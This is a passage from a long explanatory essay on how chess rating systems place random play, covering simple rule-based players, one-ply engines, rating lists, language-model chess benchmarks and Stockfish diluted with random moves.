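| Match | Gap with draws | Gap without draws |
|---|---|---|
| Mater above random | 181 | 395 |
| Capturer above mater | 44 | 242 |
| Sum of these two gaps | 225 | 637 |
| Capturer above random, measured directly | 60 | 726 |

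Leaving out draws makes the ratings much closer to additive. The chained gap is nearly four times the direct gap with draws, but 12 percent smaller than the direct gap without them. Leaving out draws also puts the capturer ahead of the mater, which agrees with the result of their match. The chained and direct gaps still differ by 89 points, much more than chance would explain, since the statistical errors are about 4 points.

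The capturer's gap grows from 60 to 726 points, though its games are the same. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the capturer's score against a random mover and the second measures how much more often it wins than loses. The choice of measure also affects rarity, because it determines which policies count as at least as good as a given one. Against a random mover, the mater has the higher expected score, but the capturer has the better ratio of wins to losses.

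Leaving out draws discards more than four fifths of the capturer's games against the random mover. It also ignores a real weakness, because a player who reaches overwhelming positions and then stalemates the opponent is worse than one who wins from them. Finally, it gives no finite rating gap when one side never loses, which soon becomes a problem further up the scale.

### Both rules together

The next player in sje's thread checkmates if it can, otherwise captures or promotes if it can, and otherwise moves at random. In a million games against a random mover, it won 847,606, lost 2,529 and drew 149,865. That is a rating gap of 430 points, and four more matches of a million games each gave 430 or 431.

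Together the two rules are worth far more than the sum of their separate values, 181 and 60 points. Capturing gives a player a large advantage, but the player needs the mating rule to use it. With both rules, draws fall from 82 percent to 15 percent. Without draws, the combined gap is 1010 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate gaps (395 + 726).

Edwards found it interesting that the random mover could win any of these games. Blass was not surprised, and pointed to the quick mate on h4 after White has moved the f- and g-pawns. By Labelle's exact calculation, random play produces a mate on Black's second move about once in 30,700 games. The random mover played Black in half a million games of each match, so this mate accounts for at most about 16 of its roughly 2500 wins. The other wins must have come later in the game, perhaps because a player that always captures will also make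 captures that expose its own king.

### Players that look one move ahead

The mate-and-capture player considers only its own next move and does not evaluate positions. Chess engines search by trying out moves and scoring the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates who is winning. Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

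Muller hoped to create a series of players with strengths between random play and ordinary engines by having them search but evaluate positions with random numbers. At one ply, such a player moves purely at random. A deeper search favours positions that leave the player many moves, because each extra move is another chance of a high random number, which programmers call the Beal effect. Muller's first attempt failed because the search also found forced mates, and a player that can find a mate six moves ahead has a huge advantage over a random mover even if it otherwise plays at random. In sje's thread, Blass guessed that finding mates was worth about 400 points and the whole effect more than 1000.

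Some engines do not search at all, such as Muller's N.E.G., which works out the exchanges of pieces that each move could start. Muller expected N.E.G. to beat a random mover too heavily for a reliable rating, provided it avoided stalemate, and to lose just as heavily to an engine that searches one ply with a real evaluation.

In nionita's thread, Kai Laskos tested the whole jump from random play to a one-ply search in a single match, using the engine Andscacs. The one-ply version won 39,993 of 40,000 games against the random version and drew the other 7. The match software calculated a gap of 1623 points, with an error of 165.

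The random mover won no games, so that figure depends entirely on its seven draws. With 14 draws, the gap would have been 120 points smaller, and with none it would have been infinite. Muller objected that nobody can get a reliable rating difference from a score of 0.01 percent, because the formula is far too sensitive at scores that low.

Laskos replied that engines do follow the formula over large rating gaps, and that in earlier tests small gaps had added up correctly over a range of 1400 points. Muller answered that those tests had weakened healthy engines only by making them search fewer positions. Engines that are weak for other reasons, such as a badly wrong evaluation, might behave differently. The capturer's results support Muller on this point, since they don't fit the formula even over a gap of 60 points.

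Laskos also wanted to show that a random mover occasionally draws with a complete engine. It drew about one game in 5700 against one-ply Andscacs, which is within the range Dailey had guessed for a one-ply search. If one-ply Andscacs is deterministic, about one deterministic policy in 5700 gets at least a draw with it, a rarity of 12.5 bits. The random mover won none of 40,000 games, so with 95 percent confidence the share of policies that beat Andscacs is below 3 in 40,000, a rarity above 13.7 bits.

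### Draws that the stronger side gave away

Draws against a random mover usually result from the engine's own mistakes. In *future of top engines* (2019), TalkChess user Zenmastur ran 10,000 games between Stockfish, searching one ply, and a random mover, from balanced opening positions. Stockfish won 9985 games and drew 15, which corresponds to a rating gap of 1250 points. Of the draws, 13 were stalemates and 2 were repetitions.

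Blass showed in the same thread how little material a careful player needs to beat a random mover. He played five games against Brutus RND, a random mover on a public rating list, with only his king and one pawn against its full set of pieces. He won four games, promoting his pawn to a queen in each, and drew one. In the draw, the random mover captured the pawn, but Blass's king then took pieces until the random mover had only a king and a bishop left, too little to give mate. He suspected that engines would do worse under the same handicap because they do not adapt their play to the opponent.

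In *testing the random mover agianst small depths* (March 2024), Blass played a random mover against many engines at one ply, 500 games each. The random mover won no games. The table lists the draws, the rating gap they imply, and each one-ply engine's rating in a separate league Blass ran, where 100 versions of various engines all played each other. One-ply Caissa, which came last in that league, is rated zero.

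| Engine at one ply | Draws in 500 games | Gap above random | League rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsidian | 1 | 1200 | 470 |
| Igel | 0 | infinite | 425 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 2 | 1079 | 412 |
| Seer | 15 | 727 | 382 |
| Clover | 1 | 1200 | 371 |
| RubiChess | 1 | 1200 | 363 |
| Alexandria | 2 | 1079 | 363 |
| Berserk | 0 | infinite | 266 |
| Caissa | 75 | 436 | 0 |

The two orders agree about Caissa but about little else. Berserk won all 500 of its games against the random mover, while Seer drew 15. This difference is real, since an engine that draws 3 percent of its games would play 500 without a draw only about once in four million attempts. Yet Seer finished 116 points above Berserk in the league. Seer's lead there is likely but not certain to be real, because each player had only 198 games and the ratings have errors of up to about 35 points. The differences between zero, one and two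 draws against the random mover are not meaningful, even though the calculated rating gap is 1079 points with two draws and infinite with none.

All of Seer's draws were repetitions. The random mover completed the repetition in Clover's only draw, RubiChess's only draw and one of Alexandria's two. An engine that searches one ply doesn't look at the opponent's replies, so it doesn't anticipate such a move. Caissa drew more than 50 games by repetition, and most of its other draws were stalemates. Michal Witanowski, who wrote Caissa, explained that it discards some of its own moves before searching them, which most other engines don't do at this stage. He planned to change this and expected the change to add about 200 points in such tests but make no real difference in normal games.

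Caissa's result is almost the same as the mate-and-capture player's, which also drew 15 percent of its games and stood 430 points above random play. Nobody in these threads played the two against each other, but Dailey was confident that a modern one-ply search would crush any combination of simple rules "beyond reason". If so, two players can get nearly the same rating from games against a random mover and still differ greatly in strength.

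Caissa gave away fewer draws when it searched deeper, 33 at two plies and 20 at three. Its league rating rose 337 points from one ply to three, but its lead over the random mover grew by only 240. Other engines behaved strangely at these depths. Stockfish, for example, was rated 217 points lower at two plies than at one. One reader thought all fixed-depth tests were useless, but Blass considered them useful for setting a minimum rating. He still planned to limit the number of positions searched instead, because engines stop giving away these draws once the limit is high enough.

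Moving first was worth 22 points in Blass's league, at the top of this range, and less than a thousandth of that between random movers.

### Players worse than random

Andscacs's developer, who posts as cdani, also wrote A-Worst, a version that tries to play the worst possible move. In nionita's thread, Laskos played 1000 games between A-Worst and a random mover. A-Worst won none, lost 812 and drew 188, which puts it 394 ± 25 points below random play.

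Two earlier attempts had given very different results because of faults in the programs. In the first, which nionita's thread also records, A-Worst won 68 games and appeared to be 455 points below random play, but the random mover had sometimes made illegal moves or run out of time. After Laskos fixed that, A-Worst lost 998 games and drew 2, a gap of 1200 points. Laskos then noticed that A-Worst disconnected whenever a game went much beyond 500 moves. The match software scored each disconnection as a loss, so long draws had probably been counted as losses. After cdani removed the limit, the gap shrank to 394.

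Searching further ahead hardly makes A-Worst any worse. In matches of 4000 games, it came out 372 points below random play at one ply and 386 points below at seven, a difference that could be due to chance. A player can lose only if the opponent gives mate, and a random mover usually misses its opportunities. A-Worst sometimes takes a piece because doing so allows mate on the next move, but the random mover doesn't play the mate. When two copies of A-Worst played each other, 93 percent of the games were draws.

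Blass described a better way to lose, which is to play well enough at first to win nearly all the opponent's pieces, then use the extra material to force the opponent to give mate. Guenther Simon doubted that this would be as easy as it sounds, because in ordinary chess, unlike losing chess, a player can decline a capture. Laskos thought that a strong engine could do it and would end up more than 2000 points below random play.

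The random mover's score is an average over policies, so if some policies do better than it, others must do worse. The worse ones need not be designed to lose. In *future of top engines*, a contributor called Ovyron listed the ratings of odd players from a tournament that somebody had described in a video. The lowest was Worstfish, which plays the move that Stockfish rates lowest, at 270 points below the random mover. A "pacifist" that avoids mates, checks and captures was 165 points below the random mover, and a player that always makes the alphabetically first move was 143 points below. A player that moves its pieces to the squares where pieces most often survive was 110 points below, slightly worse than one that moves them to the most dangerous squares.

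Ovyron and Simon (2019), in *future of top engines*, disagreed about where to put the zero point. Ovyron wanted the worst possible player at zero, so that no rating would be negative. Simon preferred to keep random play at zero and give negative ratings to players below it, since losing on purpose is a different game from chess. Robert Pope added a practical reason for Simon's choice. If the worst player defined zero, every rating, including Stockfish's, would rise whenever somebody wrote a worse one. Blass doubted that a single worst player exists, because the best way to lose depends on the opponents.

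## Rating lists that include a random mover

Some chess rating lists include a random mover among hundreds of ordinary engines. Its rating depends on how its opponents did against everyone else, not just on one match. It also depends, to a surprising degree, on how often those opponents crash, run out of time or fail to deliver checkmate.

### Brutus RND on the CCRL list

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) are the work of a group of testers who play engines against each other under standard conditions. In June 2018, the last place on their list for fast games belonged to Brutus RND, the random mover that Blass beat with a king and a pawn. An answer to *What would be the Elo of a computer program that plays random moves?*, a question on Chess Stack Exchange, gives its record at the time. It had a rating of 205, with no wins, 242 losses and 64 draws. Its score and the resulting gap are

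score = (64 × 0.5) / 306 ≈ 0.1046

gap = 400 × log10(0.8954 / 0.1046) ≈ 373 points

Brutus RND therefore performed about 373 points below its average opponent, give or take about 40 points for chance in 306 games. The estimate's dependence on opponents' mistakes is a bigger problem. According to the answer, the draws arose because faulty programs repeated the position or occasionally gave stalemate, usually when they were far ahead in material. If the same opponents had made half as many of these mistakes, the gap would have been 503 points. If they had made none, or if the draws were left out, there would be no finite gap.

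FIDE's rules would also limit how far a random mover's rating could fall. The same answer notes that neither player's FIDE rating changes when one beats someone more than 735 points weaker, and that the lowest FIDE rating at the time was 1000. So even the weakest rated humans could not have pushed a random mover below 265, however easily they beat it.

### A list with random play at zero

Adam Hair, who spent years testing weak engines, applied Dailey's convention. He used a program called Ordo to calculate ratings for a list of engines he called the Also-Rans, then shifted them all so that Brutus RND had a rating of 0.

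Hair later added these engines to CCRL's database and published the combined ratings in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*. The ratings are as of 31 March 2013, after about a million games. The merged list uses CCRL's own zero and a different rating program, Bayeselo. It shows only the best version of each engine and omits Brutus RND, but a forum member put the random mover at about 200. Subtracting 200 from every rating therefore puts random play at roughly zero.

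| Engine | Rating | Points above random play | Stated error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 3320 | 3120 | +17 / −16 | 1644 |
| Stockfish 2.3.1 | 3215 | 3015 | +18 / −18 | 951 |
| EasyPeasy | 626 | 426 | +420 / −415 | 698 |
| N.E.G. | 525 | 325 | +520 / −515 | 435 |
| Ram | 508 | 308 | +538 / −533 | 435 |
| LaMoSca | 455 | 255 | +591 / −586 | 286 |
| CPP1 | 424 | 224 | +622 / −617 | 255 |
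| ACE | 309 | 109 | +737 / −732 | 473 |
| POS | 278 | 78 | +768 / −762 | 298 |

Houdini, the strongest engine on Hair's list, is 3120 rating points above the random mover. Under the Elo formula, the random mover would score one point against it in every 63 million games. Another answer on the Stack Exchange page cites a far lower estimate by Claude Shannon, who put the chance of random play beating Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion, at about 1 in 10^75. That corresponds to a gap of 30,000 rating points, almost ten times the range of Hair's list. Laskos's gap of 1623 points for a one-ply search is about half that range.

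The stated errors at the bottom of the list are a poor guide to the uncertainty in the game results. POS scored 18.6 percent in 298 games, which is enough to determine its rating relative to its opponents to within about 50 points, yet its stated error is more than 760. For all eleven engines rated below 800, the rating plus the stated error falls between 1045 and 1049. These sums would not be so close by chance, so the errors probably reflect how the program did the calculation.

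To deal with crashes, Hair threw out every game that ended in a time forfeit or an illegal move, as he explained in sje's thread. This rule would overrate an engine that mostly hangs when it is losing, because the discarded games would be its losses. Hair therefore excluded such engines. He acknowledged that some engines on the merged list still lost on time or made illegal moves, and said that those with more than 400 games were more reliable. Of the six lowest-rated, only N.E.G., Ram and ACE had played that many.

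The rule does not cover engines that keep running but cannot win. Hair found that some could not give mate even with an overwhelming advantage in material, and that these were the engines drawing with Brutus RND and POS. Robert Pope suggested that a weak program may find several moves that all lead to mate in three or more, and keep choosing one that makes no progress until the position repeats. It would be harder to justify throwing out these draws than games that end in a crash, because failing to mate with an extra queen is a weakness in the engine's play, while a crash is arguably a software fault.

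### Forfeits and missing rungs

Muller once tried to measure the weakest engines in the Promo division of ChessWar, a tournament for chess programs. Their ratings came out below zero, and he suspected that even those were several hundred points too high. He wrote in sje's thread that the ratings at the bottom would have fallen further with more engines of intermediate strength.

Forfeits were a large part of the problem. Many engines in ChessWar were so buggy that they sometimes hung just before giving mate and lost on time to an opponent who might be 3000 points weaker. Under the Elo formula, a side 3000 points weaker should score about one point in 32 million games. If it scores one point in a hundred games instead, a rating program can fit the result only by moving the two ratings much closer together.

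If the stronger engine forfeits a fixed share of its games and wins all the others, the measured gap depends only on that share. The gap is 798 points if the engine forfeits 1 percent of its games, 512 points at 5 percent and 382 points at 10 percent, whether the real difference in play is 1000 points or 10,000.

Muller's remedy was a ladder of engines 100 points apart, where an occasional forfeit has little effect on the measured gap. An engine with a true lead of 100 points should score 0.640. If it also forfeits 1 percent of its games, it scores 0.634, which corresponds to 95 points. Over thirty such steps, a true gap of 3000 points would be measured as about 2860, whereas a direct match would measure it as 798. But Muller expected that a ladder reaching down to POS or a random mover would be "very, very long".

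In *Near-random movers*, a 2019 TalkChess thread, Pope asked about a player that searches normally but evaluates positions with random numbers. It had rated 600 points above a player like the mater. Muller later estimated in the same thread that the gap between engines that do not search, including random movers, and those that use alpha-beta search might be as much as 5000 points. (Alpha-beta is the standard method of looking ahead, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.) He thought nothing existed in between to measure the gap. Spanning it would take fifty steps of 100 points each. If rating gaps add, Pope's player is about 780 points above random play, which would cover less than a sixth of the distance.

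Hair's merged list has no such gap. N.E.G., which does not search, is rated 525, and the next engine up is only 86 points higher. Between POS and 1000, no two neighbours are more than 115 points apart. Muller told a CCRL tester that the problem was probably not specific to N.E.G.'s rating, and that more games would not help, because all the ratings in that region were "totally off". A conventional engine this low on the list is often there because of a bug. In games where the bug doesn't appear, it can play quite well and beat much stronger opponents, especially if they have bugs of their own. Results between such engines therefore reflect how often each one breaks down more than which one plays better.

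Muller's figure of 5000 points is a guess, and nobody has built the ladder that would test it. But his explanation does account for why N.E.G. stands only about 325 points above Brutus RND on the merged list, which is otherwise puzzling. With that gap, the formula gives the random mover 13 percent of the points in a match between them, far more than Muller expected.

The tester, Tirsa Poppins, was looking for very weak programs that work properly, and listed five random movers or engines with a random setting. Roland Chastain suggested adding Iota, but it plays the first legal move it finds rather than a random one. Poppins found that version 0.3 always opens by moving a knight to a3, and that two copies play the same 14-move draw every time. Poppins thought that Sapeli, an ordinary engine that moves at random on its lowest setting, would make a good bottom anchor for CCRL's blitz list. Using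 it would set the list's zero without changing the gaps between ratings.

By May 2026, the CCRL blitz list had grown to nearly two million games by 2,782 programs, with Stockfish 17.1 at the top, rated 3792 (CCRL, 2026). Extra games make the ratings at the top more precise, but the bottom of the list has too few sound engines.

Blass asked how far the best engine stands above the worst engines that beat a random mover in more than 99.9 percent of games. Answering this does not require an exact gap between the random mover and the engines. Random play only determines which engines qualify, and the comparison is between engines that can reliably finish a won game.

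### Language models against a random mover

In 2024, Maxim Saplin set up chess games in which large language models played Black against a random mover. The first models he tested won no games, while the chess engine Stockfish won all of its games, in 32 moves on average. Most of the models' draws came from reaching the 200-move limit, and Saplin thought the models played as if their aim was to keep the game going.

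*LLM CHESS* (2025) describes the benchmark that grew out of this experiment. On each turn, the model can view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three faulty replies while choosing a single move, or if it uses more than ten exchanges without moving. A faulty reply can be an illegal move or text that the program running the game cannot interpret.

The results cover 79 models, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025. Only 13 scored more than half the points against the random mover. Another 31 scored some points but less than half, and the other 35 lost every game. Those 35 always lost by breaking the rules of the exchange rather than by checkmate, so their zeros don't measure how well they could play chess.

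Forfeits greatly lowered the score of o3-mini on its low setting, one of the weaker models. It scored 37.5 percent in 56 games, which would put it below random play. The percentages in the results correspond to 3 wins, 36 draws, 1 loss by checkmate and 16 forfeits. In the 40 games it did not forfeit, it did slightly better than the random mover.

DeepSeek-R1 forfeited more than half of its games and scored 32.3 percent. *LLM CHESS* also combined it with versions of GPT-4.1, which is better at following the required format. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9 percent, a gain of about 220 rating points. Some of the gain may come from the other models' suggestions, but GPT-4.1 and its smaller version both scored below 50 percent on their own.

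The form of the questions had an even larger effect. In matches of 30 games, o4-mini on its low setting scored 73.3 percent with the usual three options and 96.7 percent when every request included the board and legal moves and it only had to choose a move. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 410 points, although 30-game matches leave a wide margin of error.

GPT-4 32K, an older model, never forfeited, but 97 percent of its games reached the move limit. Its score of 48.5 percent would put it 10 rating points below random play. As with the capturer, so many games were drawn that a difference in skill could have little effect on the rating.

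### Putting the results on a human scale

To connect these scores to human ratings, *LLM CHESS* used Dragon, a commercial engine with adjustable skill levels. Each level has an estimated rating on chess.com, where people play online. Several of the better language models played Dragon at its lowest levels. A program then found the rating at which a model's expected score would equal its actual score, and added 35 points because the model always played Black.

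The best of these models, o3 on its low setting, got a rating of 758. The average chess.com player is rated about 611, and Magnus Carlsen is rated 2839. The random mover also played 1000 games against each of Dragon's four lowest levels, and got a rating of −122.3.

The chained gap from the random mover to o3 is 880 points. In 41 direct games, o3 won 38 and drew 3, which implies a gap of 568 points, or 603 after the same correction for playing Black. If the true gap were 880 points, o3 would draw three or more of these games only about one time in forty. This is not enough evidence to be sure that the gaps don't add, but the direct games suggest a smaller gap between random play and o3 than the chain through Dragon does.

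On its low setting, o3-mini lost its match with the random mover, but its games against Dragon put it slightly above random play. This may be because Dragon can finish a game sooner than a random mover can, which gives the model fewer chances to break the format.

*LLM CHESS* also says that a game counts as a loss against Dragon if a reply takes longer than ten minutes, but is excluded if the opponent is the random mover. The published game totals suggest that the reported scores exclude these games in both cases. For o4-mini on its high setting, 8 of 30 games at Dragon's second level had such timeouts, so whether they are excluded or counted as losses could change the model's rating considerably.

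Models have improved quickly since these tests. In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. In April 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with 1511, ahead of GPT-5 with 1087.

By June 2026, the *LLM Chess* leaderboard was rating many language models from their games against the random mover, whose own rating came from games against Dragon. If a model had played both opponents, the calculation combined the results. A model that had won all its games, or lost all of them, got no rating.

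Bridging in this way has odd consequences near the top. If the random mover is rated −122, a model that scores 99 points in 100 games against it is rated about 676. That is above the average human rating on chess.com, although the model may never have played anyone who was trying to win. If it had drawn one of the games it won, its rating would be about 71 points lower.

### A random mover fixed at 400

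In another list, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the organizer assigned the random mover a rating of 400 instead of measuring it, because 400 is the lowest rating allowed on Lichess, a free chess website. The other anchors are two versions of Maia, a neural network that imitates human players, at 1628 and 1816, and an engine called Eubos at 2357. The ratings of these three come from thousands of games on Lichess. The language models play the anchors and each other, and a model forfeits if it makes a second illegal move after a warning.

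In November 2026, the random mover was 71st of 141 players. It had won 1458 games, lost 485 and drawn 60, a score of 74 percent. Brutus RND, which plays the same way, had not won any of its 306 games on the CCRL list. Random play rarely produces checkmate, so nearly all of the random mover's wins must be forfeits.

Kimi K2's first attempt at a move is legal 81.5 percent of the time. If its second attempt is no better, the chance of two illegal attempts in a row, which forfeits the game, is 0.185², or about 3.4 percent per turn. At that rate, the model would get through 40 turns without forfeiting in only about a quarter of its games. The warning after the first illegal attempt probably makes the second somewhat better, but Kimi K2 lost 180 of its 289 games, with no draws, and has a rating of −138. Under the same assumption, a model whose first attempts are legal 95 percent of the time would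 complete 40 turns in about 90 percent of games.

The list has no minimum rating. chessbenchllm explains that with one, many early models would have the same rating despite clear differences between them. Of the 136 language-model entries, 70 were rated below the random mover, and the lowest were rated −500. Some models had several entries with different settings, and many ratings were based on only a few games. Gemini 4 Carbon was the highest-rated language model, at 2243 from 13 games.

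The organizer chose the gap of 1228 points between the random mover and the weaker Maia, and it is probably too small. A reader of *Chess Elo of random play* noted that people rated 400 to 500 on chess websites know how the pieces move and can see captures, and would probably beat a random mover consistently. The rating of −122 from Dragon is consistent with this, although chess.com and Lichess ratings are not interchangeable. If 400 is too high for the random mover, correcting it would lower the strongest models' ratings only a little, because their games against Maia and Eubos anchor them. The ratings of models that mostly play the random mover and each other would fall along with the random mover's.

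## Strong engines diluted with random moves

Rating lists have few sound engines between the random mover and ordinary programs in strength, but programmers can make some by replacing more and more of a strong engine's moves with random ones. If the last version plays entirely at random, the series runs from the strong engine down to the random mover.

### Edwards's candles

Steven Edwards proposed this method in 2013, in the post that opened sje's thread. He would start with a program that never moves at random and has a rating of, say, 2800. He would then add enough randomness for the new version to perform 100 points worse than the old one over more than 1000 games between them. The new version would then play a slightly more random one, and so on until every move is random.

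If the random mover is rated near zero, the ladder needs 28 steps of 100 points each. With 1000 games per match and no draws, the errors would combine to about 60 points over the whole ladder. Building it would take more than 28 matches, because nobody knows in advance how much randomness lowers a rating by 100 points, so each step needs some trial and error.

Edwards later gave a more detailed recipe, also in sje's thread. It starts with an open-source engine such as Stockfish, called Candle-0. In the diluted versions, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 after each search. If the number is below a threshold, the program plays a random legal move instead of the one it found. The threshold is 0.01 for Candle-1, 0.02 for Candle-2 and so on up to Candle-100, which always plays randomly. Edwards wanted all of them to play each other for about a year, in games of up to an hour per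 player. But 101 players form 5050 pairs, and one computer playing two-hour games nonstop would finish only about 4400 in a year, which is less than one game per pair.

Blass suggested using the same 101 players with less work. Each would play 1000 games against the next one down, for 100,000 games in all. He would then repeat this with every second player, which takes 50 matches, and compare the two totals. They should agree if rating gaps add, so the comparison tests the plan's main assumption. The test is not very sensitive, because the errors combine to about 110 points over 100 matches and 78 points over 50. Only a disagreement of 270 points or more would stand out from chance.

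### Other ways to weaken an engine

Dailey disliked the idea of a program that plays like a top grandmaster and then blunders. He suggested having the engine rank all the legal moves from best to worst. The weakest player draws a random number and plays the move at that place on the list, which is plain random play. Each stronger player draws one more number than the player below it, with each new number falling between 1 and the previous one, and plays the move at the last number drawn.

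Each extra draw halves the average distance from the top of the list. With 30 legal moves, the chosen move is on average 14.5 places below the best one after one draw, 7.25 places after two, and less than 0.00003 places after twenty. A player with two draws finds the best move 13 percent of the time and plays the worst one time in 900. Dailey expected such players to be more consistent from move to move. Ranking every move also slows the engine, which he guessed would lower its rating by about 100 points, so this ladder would stop short of the engine's full strength.

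In sje's thread, Miguel Ballicora proposed a similar scheme: one player chooses at random among the top half of the moves, another among the top 30 percent, and so on. He suggested using several engines of different strengths to rank the moves, which would give a separate series of players for each engine. A player that chooses among all the moves plays randomly no matter which engine ranks them, so every series starts at the same level. One could therefore use each series to rate the same known engine relative to random play and check whether the ratings agree.

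Dailey also suggested limiting the number of positions the engine searches to 100, 200, 400 and so on, without inserting random moves. In one of Blass's 2024 leagues, Stockfish gained 272 points when its limit rose from 512 to 1024 positions, 326 points at the next doubling and 247 at the one after. Limiting the search produces more natural mistakes than inserting random moves does, but it doesn't produce players weak enough to fill the bottom of the scale, since most engines beat the random mover in nearly every game even when they look only one move ahead.

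Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's developers, thought a reference player should be weak but still play recognizable chess. His design scores each move, without searching, by the squares the pieces stand on and the exchanges that could follow. It breaks ties by a fixed rule so that every copy plays the same moves. Muller replied that his engine N.E.G. already worked almost this way. Costalba also wanted to end a game as soon as the engine evaluated one side as a rook ahead, because such a player would rarely checkmate. That would have turned most of the capturer's draws into wins. A rule for ending games can therefore change ratings as much as a change of player.

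### Searching with random evaluations

Muller's own plan relied on the Beal effect, in which a search with random evaluations plays better than choosing moves at random. In a two-ply search, the engine gives a random number to the position after each possible reply, then scores each of its own moves by the lowest number among the replies, on the assumption that the opponent will choose that one. A move that allows 10 replies gets the lowest of 10 numbers, and a move that allows 30 gets the lowest of 30. The first move scores higher three times in four, because the lowest of all 40 numbers has a 30 in 40 chance of belonging to the second. The engine therefore tends to choose moves that restrict its opponent, although it is programmed with only the rules of chess. With a third ply, it also tends to keep its own options open.

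Forced mates spoiled Muller's first attempt. They arise because the engines give checkmate a fixed score that is better than any random number. Muller complained in sje's thread that these engines play "like complete idiots" and then suddenly announce mate in 11 moves.

He proposed a remedy but had not yet tried it. The search would continue past checkmate to the capture of the king. The side without a king could then only pass, while the other side kept moving until the search reached its full depth and took the highest random number among the positions it could reach. An earlier mate leaves room for more moves, so there are more positions to choose from and the highest number is usually larger. For example, the best of 900 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.999, while the best of 30 averages 0.968. The engine would therefore tend to play quick mates, though not always. Each extra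 ply of search would add another level to the ladder.

Blass argued that finding mates is part of the Beal effect, since a checkmated opponent has no moves. To measure this part separately, he suggested an engine that searches to a fixed depth but uses the results only to give mate and avoid being mated, and otherwise moves at random. Edwards's mater, which was rated 181 points above random play over a million games, is roughly the one-move version of this engine.

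Muller also left open which distribution the random numbers should come from. The choice matters because stalemates and repetitions score exactly 0, and the distribution determines whether 0 is a good score or a poor one. If every position had a random score, the choice would make no difference, because the search only compares scores to find the larger one.

### Elo World

Tom Murphy VII ran the fullest tournament of this kind and described it in *Elo World*, a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019* (2019). SIGBOVIK is a joke conference, and when Coulom (2019) recommended the paper to TalkChess in *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines*, Daniel Shawul could not decide whether it was serious. The tournament was a serious effort that took tens of thousands of hours of processor time.

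The 53 players included the random mover, the strange players whose ratings Ovyron had listed from a video, and some that used a neural network to guess which piece stood on each occupied square. Others were two levels of a 1989 Chessmaster game for the Nintendo Entertainment System and several settings of the modern engines Stockfish and Topple. The strongest was Stockfish limited to a million positions per move.

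Even on its weakest setting, Stockfish easily beat all the simple players. Murphy pointed out that such results cannot show whether a simple player would win one game in a million or one in 10^100. He therefore added 15 players that mix moves from the strongest Stockfish with random moves. The random share is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1024 for ten of them, and 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, 31/32 and 63/64 for the other five.

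The ratings use more than 400 games for every combination of White and Black, over 1.1 million in total. Every player starts at 1000. A program then goes through the games in random order and adjusts both players' ratings after each one:

new rating = old rating + k × (actual score − expected score)

One player gains what the other loses, and k sets the size of the adjustments. The order of the games affects the ratings. If the random mover beat Stockfish once, their ratings would change little at the start, when both are 1000, but a great deal at the end, when they are thousands of points apart. To reduce this effect, the program made 20 passes through the games with smaller and smaller values of k. Murphy repeated the calculation 19 times and took each player's median rating. The middle half of the results was within 1 or 2 percent of the median.

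The table shows the ratings of most of the diluted versions.

| Share of random moves | Rating | Points above random play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2644 | 2205 |
| 1/1024 | 2638 | 2199 |
| 1/128 | 2522 | 2083 |
| 1/64 | 2426 | 1987 |
| 1/16 | 2020 | 1581 |
| 1/8 | 1690 | 1251 |
| 1/4 | 1278 | 839 |
| 1/2 | 976 | 537 |
| 3/4 | 752 | 313 |
| 7/8 | 601 | 161 |
| 15/16 | 521 | 82 |
| 63/64 | 463 | 24 |
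| All | 439 | 0 |

Random moves hurt a strong player far more than good moves help a random one. Stockfish loses its first 100 points when about one move in 150 is random, but the random mover needs about one good move in 13 to gain 100. Edwards's steps of one percent would therefore be very uneven, with the first lowering the rating by about 150 points and the last by about 15.

One game shows how quickly a random move can do damage. "Swarm", a player that moves its pieces towards the enemy king, faced the version of Stockfish that plays one move in 16 at random. On its fifth move, the diluted Stockfish pushed a pawn that allowed immediate checkmate.

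Murphy suggested using the dilutions themselves as a scale, like the Scoville scale, which rates a chilli by how much it must be diluted before tasters stop noticing the heat. The stronger of the two Chessmaster levels, for instance, rated 989, about the same as Stockfish playing half its moves at random. A player that always leaves its opponent as few legal moves as possible, much like a two-ply search with random evaluations, rated 597, about the same as Stockfish playing seven in eight moves at random.

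### What the 477 figure means

People usually quote a rating of 477 for random play, which comes from Murphy's video about the tournament. The rating in the paper is 439. In the video, Stockfish had a rating of 2708, which was 2231 points above random play, compared with a gap of 2205 points in the paper.

The ratings of 477 and 439 aren't on the same scale as human ratings. One player gains the points the other loses, so the average stays at the starting value of 1000, and the 53 published ratings do average 1000. The random mover's 439 therefore means it was 561 points below the average of these players. The LessWrong post on perfect play added 477 to an estimated gap between random and perfect play, but the result can't be compared with Magnus Carlsen's rating.

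Critics have objected that about a third of the players were worse than random. In Murphy's paper, 16 of the 53 players rated below the random mover. Five were within 10 points of it, too close to be sure of the order, but the other 11 were about 40 or more points lower. If the 16 were removed and the gaps between the remaining players stayed the same, the random mover would rate about 165. Its rating of 477 therefore can't be treated as an absolute number, but the objection doesn't show that the gap of about 2200 points is wrong.

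Another complaint is that several players were deterministic, meaning they always chose the same move in the same position. Two such players may repeat the same game 400 times, which gives no more information than playing it once. At least three of the simple players were deterministic, and one of them won every game as Black when it played itself. But this affects only a few of the 2809 combinations of White and Black. It can't happen in the random mover's games, because it varies its moves.

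A more serious doubt is that the calculation may have stopped too early, which would leave the ratings too close to 1000 and the gaps between them too small. The 19 runs agree closely, but they all started from 1000 and could all have stopped equally short. This scale and the human one have different zeros, so Stockfish's rating can't be compared with those of human grandmasters, though one critic thought it suspicious that some of theirs were higher.

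Murphy's paper contains a better test, a second ranking that doesn't start from 1000. It is based on how often each player would hold an imaginary champion's trophy in the long run. The trophy changes hands when its holder loses, and a coin flip decides who gets it after a draw. If results followed the Elo formula exactly, the trophy would pass from A to B as often as from B to A, and the ratio of the time each holds it would be 10^(D/400), where D is the rating gap. The trophy shares can therefore be converted into rating gaps.

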